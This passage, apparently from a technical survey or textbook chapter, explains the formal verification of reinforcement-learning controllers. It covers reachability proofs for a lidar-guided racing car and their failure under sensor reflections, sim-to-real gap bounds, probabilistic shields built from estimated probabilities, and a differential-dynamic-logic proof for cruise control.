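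The exact sets quickly become too complicated to describe, so the tools use somewhat larger ones, as many single-decision verifiers do. Over many steps, the excess can grow until the set touches a wall that the car would never reach.

Interval bounds can grow quickly even while the car is returning to the center line. Let e be the car's offset from that line, and suppose each step halves it, so the new offset is e − 0.5e. The car starts within 0.1 meters of the center. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two e's as unrelated and gives a bound of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 meters after one step. The bound grows by half at each step and reaches 0.76 meters after five, which is past the wall, although the car is actually within about 3 millimeters of the center.

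The remedy is to keep each quantity as a formula in terms of the starting state. After five steps the offset is e₀/32, where e₀ is the offset at the start. Most functions in a real model are more complicated, so the tools use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that bounds its error. For example, tanh(z) lies within 0.004 of z − z³/3 for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan's tool Flow* builds a chain of Taylor models that encloses every possible path of a moving system.

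Flow* analyzes hybrid systems, which follow differential equations and occasionally switch from one set to another. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) converts a neural network into such a system. The networks in the car study use tanh units. To compute tanh(z), Verisig runs an artificial clock t from 0 to 1 and defines g(t) = tanh(tz), which starts at 0, changes at the rate z(1 − g²), and equals tanh(z) when t reaches 1. Each layer of the network becomes one short period of motion, so Flow* can analyze the network and the car with the same mathematics.

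Newer tools do not need this translation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's output with linear bound propagation, as the ACAS Xu verifiers do, and following the motion with Taylor models. It uses Taylor models to pass the result from one step to the other, which preserves the link between the steering angle and the car's state.

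### What the proofs cost

To keep the sets small, Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20-centimeter starting range into slices and verified each one separately. They started with 0.5-centimeter slices and, if the proof failed, tried 0.2 and then 0.1. Five of the TD3 policies passed with 0.5-centimeter slices, which took 1 to 2.5 hours each on average. Two DDPG policies passed with 0.2-centimeter slices. The other four DDPG policies did not pass even at 0.1 centimeters, where the researchers stopped the calculation after ten hours. The software crashed on the remaining TD3 policy.

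The number of rays was the main limit on verification. Whenever a ray might hit either of two walls, the verifier has to follow both possibilities, so each uncertain ray multiplies the number of paths. For one of two policies with 41 rays, verification finished on 98 of 100 slices after about two weeks of processor time, leaving two slices unproven. It did not finish for the other policy, or for two policies with 61 rays. Tools at the time could therefore handle about 40 of the sensor's 1,081 rays. Bounding the neural network took only about a tenth of the total time, and most of the rest went into the car and the sensor.

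### Ten runs in each corridor

The real corridor had reflective surfaces, which the sensor model did not include. The researchers drove each 21-ray policy ten times with most of those surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor as it was:

| Policy (units per layer, number) | Proof in the model | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | Yes, 0.2 cm slices | 9 | 0 |
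| DDPG 64, no. 2 | Yes, 0.2 cm slices | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | Did not finish | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | Did not finish | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | Did not finish | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | Did not finish | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | Yes, 0.5 cm slices | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | Yes, 0.5 cm slices | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | Yes, 0.5 cm slices | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | Yes, 0.5 cm slices | 9 | 9 |
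| TD3 128, no. 2 | Yes, 0.5 cm slices | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | Software crashed | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs (91%) were safe. Ivanov and colleagues take this as a sign that verification is strongly correlated with safe behavior when the real environment resembles the model. The table doesn't support a claim quite that strong, because the policies without a proof did about as well (45 of 50 runs were safe) as the proved ones (64 of 70). It does suggest that the model was fairly accurate in the covered corridor, since all the policies had learned to drive in the model.

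In the unmodified corridor, 76 of 120 runs (63%) were safe. The proved policies were safe in 47 of 70 runs, and the others in 29 of 50.

These counts are also lenient. The researchers recorded a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, but the proofs covered a stricter constraint, that the car stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls. Some of the runs recorded as safe may have violated it.

### Why the proofs did not carry over

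A laser beam that strikes a shiny surface can bounce away instead of returning to the sensor. The sensor then detects nothing in that direction, so a wall 0.75 meters away can look like 5 meters of open space. In training, long readings came only from open space, and a car gets around a corner by steering toward open space. It can therefore steer into a wall that the sensor missed.

The evidence for this explanation is good. Covering the surfaces prevented most of the crashes, and scans recorded before crashes have rays missing. The researchers attribute the crashes that still happened in the covered corridor to faults that remained there. They also reproduced the behavior in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. Of the four policies they show, DDPG 64 no. 1 was safe in 24% of these simulated runs and 0 of 10 runs with the real car, DDPG 128 no. 2 in 51% and 4 of 10, TD3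 64 no. 1 in 75% and 9 of 10, and TD3 128 no. 1 in 83% and 9 of 10.

None of this contradicts the proofs, which cover every scan the model can produce along the car's possible paths. In the model, a ray aimed straight at a wall 0.75 meters away always reads 0.75, so the calculation never included the network's response to a reading of 5 from that ray. On the frozen lake, "always up" failed in the same way once the ice could push the robot backward.

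If the model allowed any ray to go missing at any time, no policy could be proved safe. The 21 rays would allow about two million patterns of missing rays at every step, including a scan with no readings at all, which would leave the car blind. Someone therefore has to specify which faults can occur, using data from the real corridor. The researchers also tried to train a policy that could cope with missing rays, but neither algorithm produced one.

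### Were the hard-to-verify policies the fragile ones?

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the size of the slices is related to a policy's robustness. If a policy reacts strongly to small changes in its input, its reachable set spreads quickly, and the proof needs smaller slices. Such a policy might also react strongly to a faulty ray. Their simulations fit this idea, as two policies that were hard to verify drove very different paths from slightly different starting points.

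At first sight, the road tests fit it too. Each of the five policies that passed verification with 0.5-centimeter slices was safe in nine of ten runs in the unmodified corridor. The other six, which needed smaller slices or whose verification did not finish, were each safe in at most eight.

However, all five easy policies came from TD3 and all six hard ones from DDPG, so the difference may just reflect the training algorithm. The one TD3 policy without a proof was safe in nine runs, like the others. Among the DDPG policies, the two with proofs did worse than the four without. They were safe in 2 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 40.

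Ten runs per policy are also too few to estimate success rates precisely. Nine safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the difference between eight and nine safe runs isn't meaningful, although the difference between nine and zero or two is too large to be luck. Difficulty of verification may still be a useful warning sign, but testing that would take many policies from the same algorithm, some easy to verify and some hard.

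### A proof that includes the reflections

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey, Ivanov and colleagues (2023) set out to add the reflections to the model. They had 115 recorded runs from the earlier road tests. For each scan, they estimated the car's position and heading, computed the ideal scan without reflections, and marked the rays that differed from it by more than a threshold. They then trained a classifier network to predict which rays will fail, given the car's position, heading and ideal scan. The new sensor model sets those rays to the maximum distance.

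They also trained a "denoiser", a small network meant to clean up faulty scans before the policy receives them. They used Verisig to prove that the car with the denoiser and the policy TD3 64 no. 2 gets around the corner without crashing, from the same 20-centimeter range, despite the modeled reflections. The proof needed 8,236 slices and about 2.8 years of processor time, spread over many processors. The 2019 proof for the same policy took about 90 hours.

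This is an advance because the model now includes the fault that caused the crashes. But the classifier predicts one pattern of missing rays for each position and heading, so the proof covers only those patterns. The version used for the proof got every ray right in 87% of the scans, and the researchers note that a single faulty ray can change the steering significantly. The 87% was measured on the same scans the classifier was trained on, because there was too little data to set some aside for testing.

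Waite and colleagues also checked the noise model by driving all twelve policies in simulation without the denoiser and comparing the results with the real runs. Most results were reasonably close, with the clear exception of DDPG 128 no. 2, which was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only 4 of 10 real ones. The simulated figure was still 88% with their largest classifier, which matched every recorded scan, so a better fit to those scans would not have fixed the mismatch.

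The policy in the new proof had already been safe in nine of ten runs, and the study does not verify any of the fragile ones. It also leaves a road test of the new system to future work. (It describes all twelve original policies as verified in 2019, although the results of that year list only seven.)

A later study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), avoids predicting individual rays. It uses one network to estimate the car's heading and distance from its intended path, and a simple hand-written rule to steer. It bounds the estimation error statistically, with separate bounds for different parts of the track because the errors are largest near the corner. Verisig then computes the reachable set for any error within those bounds. With 95% confidence, the car stays about 21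 centimeters from the walls for five seconds, which would not meet the 30 centimeters required in 2019. The result also does not apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because the steering rule is hand-written.

A monitor can also detect danger while the car is driving. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests one on a simulated car with one of the 2019 DDPG policies. The monitor predicts the car's path over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the car might come within 0.3 meters of a wall. With five rays missing, it caught 56% of the violations. Training its predictor on data from the faulty runs raised this to 94%, though about a quarter of its alarms were false.

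### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

Reflections are one example of what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Some researchers try to bound the whole gap instead of modeling each cause. They look for a function γ(x, u) that limits how far the real next state can differ from the model's prediction when the system takes action u in state x. If a controller is safe in the model for every disturbance up to γ, it is also safe in any system that stays within that bound.

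In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) represent γ with a neural network and prove that the bound also holds in states they did not sample, as verification requires.

Their bound is reliable only if its assumptions about the system hold, as a follow-up shows. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested an earlier controller for a small wheeled robot, designed with a bound that assumed no randomness. In a simulator with random noise, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. They then ran the simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and action, computed a new bound from the averages, and redesigned the controller. With the new controller, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

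The formal guarantee is weaker than that result. It holds with a probability of about 96% and covers only the average path. If half the runs hit an obstacle on the left and half hit one on the right, the average path could pass safely between them. More importantly, both studies measure the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, and assume the simulator is close to reality. If the simulator has no shiny surfaces, the bound does not account for them. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements with real data to future work.

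Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, moved from simulation to real hardware. They train a policy in simulation on a small region of starting states and test it on random samples from that region. Once it passes, they enlarge the region and train again. The final policies have a statistical guarantee that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of starting states in the region lead to a violation in the simulator.

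The baseline for these policies was a conventional controller with a mathematical proof of safety based on a linear model. The policy's region had about 6 times the volume of the region the proof covered for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times the volume for a quadrotor drone. The drone's ratio is larger because the drone has twelve state variables and the cart has four. In both cases, the policy's region is only about 1.6 times as wide in each dimension on average.

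On the real drone, the controller with the mathematical proof failed when the researchers switched on a large fan, while the trained policies completed the course. Policies from the first stage of training, which had the smallest verified regions, did worse than the final ones. One could not balance the pole, and neither drone policy completed the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region can indicate whether a policy is ready for use.

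That is plausible, but the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder situations, which alone could explain the improvement. The researchers ran only verified policies and the proved controller on the hardware, so nobody knows how the four policies from standard reinforcement-learning methods, which failed the statistical check in simulation, would have done on the real cart or drone. Ivanov and colleagues did drive five policies without proofs in the corridor, and three of them were safe in at least eight of ten runs.

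## Shields built from estimated probabilities

The racing-car model left out a whole class of events, the laser rays that never return. A model can also include every possible event but get the probabilities wrong, which is normal when engineers estimate them from data. Shields rely on a model to decide which actions to block, so if the model makes an unsafe action look safe, the shield lets it through.

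### How small errors add up

Total variation distance is the usual measure of how much a model differs from reality. It is the largest difference between an event's probability in the model and its actual probability. If real ice pushes the robot backward once in a hundred moves but the model omits this, the distance is 0.01.

If the distance is at most ε for every state and action, the risk of harm within T steps can differ by at most Tε. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the following argument in one of their proofs:

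1. Run the model and the real environment side by side, with the same policy and the same starting state.
2. While both are in the same state, the policy behaves identically in both. One can then pair up their random outcomes so that they move to different states with probability at most ε.
3. Over T steps, the chance that they ever separate is at most ε added up T times, or Tε.
4. If they never separate, either both come to harm or neither does. The two risks therefore differ by at most Tε.

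Suppose the probability of failure at each step is zero in the model but 0.0001 in the real system. Over 1,000 steps, the real risk is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, close to the bound of 10%. If the real probability is 0.001 per step, the risk is about 63% and the bound is 100%, which gives no useful information. The racing car made ten decisions a second, so 1,000 steps would be 100 seconds of driving.

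The bound describes the worst case, and some errors have no effect. For example, errors in the chance of sliding sideways make no difference to "always up" on the frozen lake.

### Goals with no time limit

As the time horizon T grows, the bound eventually exceeds 100% and stops being useful. A better proof would not fix this, because even a tiny difference between two models can change the result completely when there is no time limit. Failure is eventually certain under a model with a small constant chance of failure per step, but impossible under a nearly identical model where that chance is zero.

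Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, turned this into a limit on what any learning algorithm can guarantee. In their example, an agent in a starting state has two actions. On each attempt, the first leads to a good state with probability p, and the second leads to a bad state with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is and tries again. The goal is never to reach the bad state, which the first action achieves with certainty. An agent that keeps choosing the second action will eventually reach the bad state with probability 1.

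The agent's data don't distinguish the actions until an event with probability p per attempt occurs. The chance that it hasn't occurred after N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ. Yang and colleagues show that an algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) attempts to keep its chance of choosing badly at or below δ. For δ = 5%, that is about 2,300 attempts when p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can never be sure that it has made enough attempts.

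A time limit removes the problem. If p is one in a million and the task lasts 1,000 steps, the wrong action causes harm with a probability of only 0.1%, so not knowing p matters little. More generally, Yang and colleagues proved that, for goals written in linear temporal logic, an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from a limited amount of data in any environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal has been met.

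The theorem applies to agents that must learn the model from data, so it does not affect the earlier proof about "always up", which took the model as given. Extra knowledge can help these agents overcome the limitation. One option that Yang and colleagues list is knowing the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. In the example, this would tell the agent how many attempts are enough.

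### Computing a shield

To judge an action, a shield needs to know how much danger follows from it. Probabilistic model checking, which Storm used earlier to find the risk of one fixed policy, can also find the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that builds shields this way and connects them to standard training software. The procedure is:

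1. Write an MDP that keeps only the features that matter for safety.
2. Choose a safety constraint, a horizon and a risk threshold.
3. Work backward from the horizon. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left, the risk of an action is the average risk of the next states with k − 1 steps left, weighted by their probabilities. The risk of a state is that of its safest action.
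4. Allow an action if its risk is at most the threshold.

For the frozen lake with no time limit, the calculation gives these risks:

| Square | Left | Down | Right | Up | Allowed at a threshold of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 0% | All four |
| 6 | 39% | 73% | 39% | 67% | None |
| 9 | 38% | 11% | 42% | 42% | Down |
| 10 | 18% | 38% | 48% | 50% | Left |
| 14 | 10% | 4% | 7% | 8% | All four |

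The risks are lower than the earlier ones for the same squares because they assume the robot will act as safely as possible from the next move on. That can mean giving up on the goal and returning to the top row.

On square 6, no action meets the threshold. In such states, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the lowest-risk actions, here left and right. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions before each decision, while a post-shield replaces a forbidden action after the policy chooses it, for example with braking.

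### When acceptable risks add up to certain failure

The lake shield permits a policy with a 100% risk of falling into a hole. Under this policy, the robot goes down from squares 0 and 2, left from square 14, and everywhere else takes an action the shield allows. It never reaches the goal, because going left from 14 can only lead to 13, 10 or back to 14. It also never settles in the top row, so it eventually slides from square 6 into a hole, even though it obeyed the shield at every step. The shield's calculations were correct, but each one assumed that the robot would act carefully from then on, which it never does under this policy.

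Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that standard shields of this kind do not keep the total risk below a chosen limit. In one of their tests, an agent serves incoming requests before a battery runs out. A reward-seeking agent failed 47.9% of the time without a shield, and just as often with a shield that checked each state separately, whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%. A shield that took the history of the run into account kept the risk to 1%, 5% and 9.7%, respectively.

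Heck and colleagues use a small example to show a drawback of keeping track of history. An agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and a fatal one. The limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit exactly, but taking it in both rooms is certain to kill the agent.

When the agent chooses the fatal action in the first room, the shield should allow it if the policy would have avoided the fatal action in the second room. But the shield observes only the current run, so it can't check what the policy would have done there. A shield that allows the fatal action in both rooms is unsafe, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that met the limit. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield of this kind can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

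If the limit is zero, the conflict disappears, because a shield can block every action that has any chance of leading to harm. But this may leave the agent with very few actions. In one environment, a corridor with slippery cells, such a shield allowed only 2% of the actions the reward-seeking agent tried.

### Estimates and intervals

So far the shield has had the correct probabilities. In practice, someone has to estimate them by trying each action many times and counting the outcomes. The simplest shield uses the observed frequencies, called point estimates, as if they were exact.

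If an action causes no failures in 20 trials, the point estimate of its failure probability is zero. But if the true probability were 17%, 20 trials without a failure would still happen about one time in forty. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for proportions, therefore gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 17%. A shield that blocks actions with a failure probability above 10% would allow this action if it used the point estimate but block it if it used the upper limit.

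More trials bring the upper limit down, but small risks take a lot of them:

| Trials without a failure | Point estimate | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 17% |
| 36 | 0 | 9.7% |
| 368 | 0 | 1% |
| 36,900 | 0 | 0.01% |

The last row is for the per-step chance that produced a 9.5% risk over 1,000 steps, so a shield for long tasks may need tens of thousands of trials of a single action.

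A model contains many probabilities, and each interval must be wider to give 95% confidence in all of them together. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, each one gets a thousandth of the allowed 5% chance of error. Twenty clean trials then give an upper limit of 41%, compared with 17% for a single unknown probability. The number of trials needed grows slowly, though. Getting the limit below 10% takes 101 clean trials instead of 36.

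The width of the intervals also depends on the statistical method. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple, and note that other methods may give tighter intervals. With 20 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 30 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

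The upper limit on a transition's probability never reaches zero, however many trials there are, so counting alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. Engineers have to supply that knowledge, either by specifying which transitions exist or by stating the smallest probability that any existing transition can have. If they state a minimum probability, enough trials can make it very unlikely that an existing transition has gone unobserved.

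### Planning for the worst probabilities

An MDP with an interval for each probability is called an interval model. It belongs to the wider class of robust MDPs, in which each state and action has a set of possible probabilities. (Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use interval models for a different purpose. Their intervals describe how a neural policy's choices vary within a group of similar states, and the environment itself is known exactly.)

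Robust value iteration calculates risks in such a model. It treats the calculation as a game between the agent, which picks the action, and an adversary, which picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. The update for the risk β(s) of a state that is not itself unsafe is

β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed probabilities μ of Σ μ(s′) β(s′) ].

The sum is the average risk of the next states s′. The only difference from the ordinary calculation is the maximum over μ. It can be computed easily by giving every next state the lowest probability in its interval, then distributing the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each up to its upper limit until none is left.

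Going left from square 10 on the lake leads to square 9, 6 or 14, with risks of 11%, 39% and 4%. With the true probabilities of 1/3 each, the average risk is 18%, so a shield with a 20% threshold allows the move. Suppose instead that about 40 trials have narrowed each probability only to between 0.2 and 0.5. The worst case is then a probability of 0.5 for square 6, 0.3 for square 9 and 0.2 for square 14. This raises the average to about 24%, so the shield blocks the move. A full calculation would give an even higher figure, because the risks of those three squares would rise too.

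### A budget for risk

The interval calculation accounts for uncertain probabilities, but a shield that applies it to each state separately would still permit the aimless walk on the lake. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this with a violation budget, the amount of risk the policy may still take.

The budget starts at the overall limit p. At each step, the policy chooses an action and also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. Each of these budgets must be at least β for that state, so an unsafe state always needs a budget of 1. Their average, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, must not exceed the current budget. (The policy may also choose at random between actions, in which case the average covers that choice too.)

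The rules keep the average budget over many runs from rising above p. Every run that has reached an unsafe state holds a budget of 1, so the average would exceed p if more than a fraction p of the runs had reached one. The total risk therefore stays within the limit.

Suppose a robot is on square 2 of the lake with a budget of 0.2 and, for simplicity, that the probabilities are exact. If it goes down, it lands on square 6, 1 or 3. The budgets for these squares may add up to 0.6, and square 6 needs at least 0.39, which leaves about 0.1 each for squares 1 and 3. If the ice pushes the robot sideways and it later returns to square 2 with a budget of 0.1, it can no longer go down, because that move carries a 13% risk, so it must stay in the top row. The state-by-state shield would have let it keep trying to go down indefinitely.

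Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a converse. If β is exact, the best policy that is safe for every model within the intervals loses no reward under the shield. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' theorem because the two kinds of shield receive different information. In the example with two rooms, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second before it reaches either one, and the shield then permits the fatal action only in the first room. The policy has to commit in advance to what it would do in the room it does not reach, and Heck and colleagues' shields have no access to that information.

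The software spreads the spare budget evenly over the possible next states instead of searching for the best division. This keeps the safety guarantee but may reduce the reward.

### Streaming, bombs and Pac-Man

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in two versions each of three environments:

| Environment | Safety constraint | Required probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
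| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
| Grid world | Never enter a square with a bomb | 50% |
| Grid world, second version | After entering a bomb square, get to a medic within ten steps and remain there for another | 99% |
| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 95% |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost, although one move in ten goes astray | 50% |

A shield's model leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety, to keep it small. In Pac-Man, for example, a map with 28 free cells allows more than 268 million arrangements of coins. But avoiding the ghost depends only on the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, which give 4,624 states.

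The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action from a simulator, and used them to build intervals for the transition probabilities, with 95% confidence that all the intervals held at once. They then trained policies under four shields. One used the true probabilities, and another used point estimates. The other two used the intervals, one with a list of the possible transitions and the other with only a minimum probability for them.

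With small and moderate numbers of samples, the point-estimate shield often missed the required probability, although its policies frequently earned high rewards. Every interval shield that could be built met the requirement. With little data, the interval shields were much more cautious than necessary and earned less, but the gap narrowed as the number of samples increased. In slippery Pac-Man, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no policy could meet the requirement in the worst case, so no interval shield could be built.

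The experiments include too few episodes to confirm the stricter safety limits. Each safety rate is an average over three random seeds, with 15 episodes per seed. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the true rate could be as low as 92%, below the required 95% and 99%. Support for those two limits therefore comes from the proof, and the experiments mainly show how much performance is lost to caution. The ordinary media-streaming task is also a weak test of estimation error, because its constraint only counts how often the policy chooses the fast mode.

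The method also needs data on every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Sampling just one action 20,000 times in each of Pac-Man's 4,624 states would take more than 90 million simulated moves. This is feasible with a fast simulator that can start from any state. A real robot would have to visit each dangerous state many times before it had a shield to protect it.

### Learning the probabilities behind the shield

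*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to keep the agent reasonably safe while it collects the data. The agent starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. It learns by trial and error behind a shield, counts the transitions it observes, and computes new probability intervals and a new shield after every 1,000 episodes.

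The shield follows Galesloot and colleagues' earlier method, which computes worst-case risks from a fixed dataset. The shield evaluates each state separately, without accounting for the risks the agent has already taken, so it lacks the overall guarantee that a violation budget provides. By default, it allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows any action within one percentage point of the safest. The default intervals come from a method that adapts quickly but provides no confidence level.

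At the start, the agent has no data, so the intervals around the estimated probabilities are wide and a cautious shield treats nearly every action as dangerous. The shield cannot distinguish actions known to be risky from untried ones. If it blocks both, the agent never gathers the evidence that would show which untried actions are safe.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its moves and choose at random from all actions, which gives about five unprotected choices in a 100-step episode. When they restricted the random moves to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once it had found one acceptable route. As a result, it missed better routes in two of the five environments.

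Another option is an optimistic shield, which assumes the most favorable probabilities within the intervals. It permits almost everything at first and blocks an action only after the data show it is dangerous. This makes exploration easier, but the agent has to take the risks to discover them.

The researchers trained 100 agents with each configuration. In the gravity environment, the agent must visit a series of checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, the final policies earned a reward of 30.35 and were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, even though training penalized violations. With a shield based on the true probabilities, the reward was 19.86 and the unsafe rate was 4.5%. The adaptive shield had a similar unsafe rate of 3.9%, but a reward of only 8.27.

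The results also depend on how often the shield changes:

| Episodes between updates | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Antlion: reward | Antlion: unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | −2.32 | 0.0% | −10.74 | 9.7% |
| 500 | 2.95 | 1.9% | −10.46 | 11.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 12.92 | 8.2% | 6.06 | 4.0% |

In gravity, frequent updates made the agent safe but useless at its task. In antlion, where an ant has to get around a predator and may slip toward it, they made the agent both less safe and less successful. No single update interval was best in every environment, so an engineer would have to tune it for each task by trial and error, which is especially risky in a safety-critical system.

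A shield that looks further ahead usually also lowers the reward. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each of which takes 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. A finite horizon makes the calculation and the learning easier, but it has to be long enough to include the danger.

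Surprisingly, cautious shields did not always produce safer policies in a task where one aircraft has to avoid another. The agent found a mediocre route early and collected plenty of data on it, so its intervals were narrow. Better routes had wide intervals and therefore looked worse, so the shield kept the agent on the mediocre one. With the default settings, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% that the shield nominally tolerates. The shield was using its fallback rule most of the time.

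Heck and colleagues proved that if a shield of the type they construct changes in the middle of an episode, the combined behavior can be unsafe even though each version of the shield is safe. Changing the shield between episodes, as Brorholt and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### A new policy and a changed environment

The safety proof for a shield with a violation budget covers every sequence of choices the shield permits, so it holds for any policy that obeys the shield. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof, whereas a certificate for the policy itself has to cover each new set of weights. This is a strong argument for using shields in systems that keep learning.

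However, the shield must stay in place and the policy must follow it at every step, so random moves that bypass the shield are ruled out. The shield also requires the system's current state to be identified correctly. Pranger and Könighofer's tool uses a function written by the user to translate each observation into a state of the model. If a sensor reports open space where there is a wall, as the racing car's did, the shield looks up the risks for the wrong state.

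A changed environment is a more serious problem. The interval guarantee tolerates some change, since the adversary may choose different probabilities within the intervals at every step. But the intervals come from past data. If the real probabilities move outside them, the proof no longer applies, and the shield's calculation does not detect this.

Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Suppose an action fails 10 times in 1,000 trials, and then wear in a component raises its true failure chance from 1% to 10%. After another 100 trials with 10 failures, the combined estimate is 1.8%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3%. A shield with a threshold of 5% would still allow the action. The interval is narrow because there is so much data, but most of that data was collected before the wear.

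Both studies therefore depend on a fixed environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their samples from the same MDP in which the policy later acts, and Brorholt and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. Their shield adapts as its estimates of the environment improve, but it cannot detect changes in the environment itself. Discarding old data would let the estimates follow a change, but the intervals would widen and the shield would go back to blocking most actions. Another approach keeps the model unchanged and adds a runtime monitor that tests whether the system's behavior still fits it.

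## Cruise control: a proof that checks its own model while driving

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) introduced Justified Speculative Control, which combines a runtime monitor with a safety proof. They tested it on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. Engineers first prove which actions are safe in each state. As with a shield, the learner may choose only among those actions, but this restriction applies only while the car's motion fits the model used in the proof.

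### One proof for every speed and every brake

For simplicity, this example uses a stationary obstacle instead of a moving car. Let g be the gap to the obstacle and v the car's speed. Every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. The car must never hit the obstacle.

At full braking, the car needs v²/2B meters to stop, so it is safe as long as the gap is at least that large and it brakes in time. Accelerating uses up some of the gap and also lengthens the stopping distance. In T seconds the car covers AT²/2 + Tv meters and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it needs

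(v + AT)²/2B = v²/2B + (A/B)(AT²/2 + Tv)

meters to stop. The gap has to cover both distances, so the car may accelerate only if

g ≥ v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

For a car at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour), with A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the required gap depends heavily on the brakes:

| Braking rate B | Stopping distance | Smallest gap for accelerating |
| --- | --- | --- |
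| 8 m/s² (dry road) | 25 m | 27.5 m |
| 4 m/s² (wet road) | 50 m | 53 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 200 m | 206 m |

Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving claims about programs that control physical motion. If C stands for the condition on accelerating, A, B and T are positive, and the car starts with v ≥ 0, the safety claim is:

```
g ≥ v²/2B  →
  [ { ( (?C; a := A)  ∪  a := −B );
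      t := 0;
      {g′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T} }* ]  g ≥ 0
```

The part before the arrow describes the starting state. The square brackets contain a program, and the formula means that g ≥ 0 holds in every state the program can reach. ?C lets a run continue only if C is true, := sets a value, and ∪ allows either branch. Primes are rates of change, and the star repeats everything any number of times. Because the motion may stop at any moment up to T, the claim also covers the time between decisions.

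The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true however often the program repeats. The invariant here is g ≥ v²/2B. Braking for t seconds reduces the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, vt − Bt²/2, so the invariant still holds. Accelerating preserves it because of C. Since v²/2B is never negative, the invariant implies g ≥ 0.

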